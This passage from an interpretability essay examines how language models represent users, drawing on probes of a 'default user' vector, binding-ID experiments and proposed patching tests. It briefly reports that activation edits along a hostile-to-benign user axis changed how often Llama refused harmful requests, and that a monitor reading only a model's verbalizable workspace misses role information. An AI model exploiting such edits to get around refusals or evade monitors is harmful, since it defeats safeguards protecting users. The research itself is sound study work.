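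The user vectors also point in a similar direction to their mean. Their average cosine similarity with it was between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Holmov and colleagues call this mean vector the *default user*. Their probes classified it as a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, but only the result for intentions had high confidence.

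The average user vector could be the category in which a model places everyone until it learns more, but much of it may have nothing to do with users. As the study notes, the activations of transformers tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. If each user vector consists of a constant part and a varying part at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.9 means that the constant part accounts for $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the squared length. Researchers could test whether the average reflects anything about users by giving the student that vector alone and comparing its answers with those it gives without any vector. The average also depends on which texts go into it, and more than half of these came from a collection of adversarial prompts, which try to make a chatbot misbehave.

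Those prompts may also explain why four of the edits pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91. The edits changed the model's impression of the user from adversarial to benign, from sceptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant of its errors to tolerant, and from hostile to conversational. Moving along this axis also affected how often Llama refused harmful requests. The model might be sorting users into a good type and a bad type, much as Ines might assume that a rude stranger is also dishonest.

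But if most of the users it called hostile, sceptical or adversarial came from the same collection of prompts, all four edits would mostly capture the difference between those prompts and ordinary conversation. Including users who don't fit the pattern would test this. One example is a pensioner who swears at the chatbot and distrusts everything it tells him, but only wants help growing roses. If the model rates him as both hostile and benign, and the four directions separate once the data contain enough users like him, then the single axis came from the sample.

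Holmov and colleagues also compared stated cues with ordinary conversation. Probes trained on texts that began with statements such as "I don't have much money" had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar texts. On natural conversations, they scored 0.39 to 0.43, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. They conclude that explicit cues can produce different representations from those that arise in conversation. This is a serious problem for experiments that find a group direction with stated labels and then look for it in real chats.

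Part of the drop is an artefact, however. The researchers used four fixed phrasings for each value and tested the probes on new tasks with the same phrasings, so a probe could reach 0.99 just by recognizing the sentences. In the more informative reverse comparison, probes trained on Llama's beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.72 on the texts with stated cues. Different kinds of cue therefore seem to share some directions, although this result alone doesn't show that the model's other inferences depend on them.

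The biggest obstacle to finding individuated inference with this method is the list of attributes. The 13 attributes have between two and six possible values each, 44 in total. Because the probabilities for each attribute add up to 1, the model's probabilities for a user contain only $44 - 13 = 31$ independent numbers, and a perfect user vector needs to reproduce only those. Walter taught himself to code after forty years of delivering post, but the only possible answers to the education question are "school" and "university". Training doesn't reward $A$ for keeping anything else about him, so two users with the same answers to all 13 questions could end up with much the same vector even if the model distinguishes them.

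Adding questions about individual facts, such as whether this user can repair a web page, would help. Researchers could then edit the vector's position along the age dimension and check whether the answer about the web page stayed the same.

### Facts that belong to one person

Studies of *binding*, the way a model keeps track of which fact belongs to whom, are a more promising place to look for person-specific storage. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked where each person lives. Their explanation is that the activations at "Alice" and "France" share an abstract marker, a *binding ID*, while those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share a different one. For person $e$ and fact $a$ in pair number $k$, the activations are

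$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f$ represents the person or fact itself and $b$ is the marker.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the markers by averaging over many texts, then swapped the markers on the two countries. Before the swap, LLaMA 30B answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. Afterward, it got 0% right for the first person and 3% for the second, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the markers on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

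Models can therefore keep facts about two people apart without relying on what type of person each is. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the markers they use to do this depend on the order in which people and facts appear in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position becomes less reliable when a text mentions more people or things, and proposes that models also search for the name in the question or follow a pointer to the answer.

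*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts that give several facts about each person, such as their birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for these facts form a rough grid, with people along one axis and kinds of fact along the other. Moving activations along either axis made the model retrieve a different answer, as expected from the grid. This is close to how a record of an individual should work, though the texts were artificial and gave the people little character.

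Researchers can also use binding to test how a model handles a stated fact that contradicts a stereotype. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used texts that indirectly state that a nurse is male and a CEO is female. It compared the answers of Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, with the binding read from its activations. Both were less accurate when the facts contradicted the stereotype, but the activations were much less biased than the answers. So the stereotype affected how the model recorded the facts and, more strongly, how it used them. Dai and colleagues, using their own method, read the right person from the activations 95% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype and 94% when they didn't. They also used newer models, so it isn't clear whether the method or the models explain the smaller gap.

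The clothing designer might be a similar case. Gemma could have recorded that he is a man and still answered according to his hobbies. If so, a correction would have to target how Gemma answers, because Gemma has already recorded his gender.

Researchers who read activations can easily miss such records. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. Llama 3.1 70B's activations at the last token did not consistently contain the full state of the boxes. If the same is true of users, the fact that Walter repaired a page may stay in the activations at the sentence where he mentioned it until the model needs it to answer a question. A user vector taken from the last token would then contain a general impression but few particulars, and would make the model look more category-based than it is.

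A different weakness of reading activations as words is that it can miss who did what to whom. Dawlah and colleagues examined what other researchers call the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of a model's activations that can be translated into vocabulary. In three models, the full activations showed almost perfectly who had done something and who had it done to them, but the workspace showed this less well than a random part of the activations of the same size. A monitor that read only the workspace might find "Walter", "Ines", "teach" and "code", but it couldn't tell who was teaching whom, which is what makes the sentence informative about Walter.

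*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for person-specific information in a model's attention *heads*, which work in parallel within each layer to move information around the model. The study switches heads off to find a small set that makes the output fit a user's preferences in style and topic. These heads could be a sign of an individuated impression, but they might also carry the preferences of a type. To find out, researchers could swap the heads' output between two users with the same demographic profile and see whether each began to receive replies in the other's preferred style.

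### Testing Brewer's two formats

Researchers could use these methods to look for Brewer's two formats, in which a person is stored under a type or a type under a person. One test uses the earlier conversation about three retired colleagues, one of whom missed three meetings. If the model has organized the facts by person, swapping his marker with another colleague's should make it attribute the absences to the wrong man. If it has attached the absences to retired colleagues in general, the swap should make little difference.

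A model could pass this test without using Brewer's person-based format, because it might still store each man as a special case of a type, like the first anchorwoman. In the person-based format, "nurse" in a description of Janet would contain only her way of being a nurse. Activation patching could test for that. Suppose a model reads that Janet is brisk and impatient and then that she is a nurse, while a second text says only that Mary is a nurse. An experimenter replaces the activations at "nurse" in Mary's text with those from Janet's. The model should then describe Mary as brisk if the activations hold Janet's version of "nurse", and as patient if they hold a general concept of nurses.

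The text has to describe Janet before the word "nurse" for the activations at that word to reflect the description. The experimenter also needs a control text in which Janet is brisk but somebody else is the nurse. If the activations at "nurse" from the control text also make the model treat Mary as brisk, they merely reflect the surrounding text, whether or not it describes the nurse.

The binding experiments suggest that the model would treat Mary as patient. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations for a country from one text to another, the model treated the new country as the person's home, much as if the activations contained only the country and a marker. The name and the fact carry matching markers, which don't put either one under the other. This is more like Kunda and Thagard's network, where all concepts have the same status, than like either of Brewer's formats. But France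 is the same country whoever lives there, so the models didn't need to form a personal version of it in these experiments. Nursing would be a fairer test of Brewer's claim because it differs from one nurse to the next.
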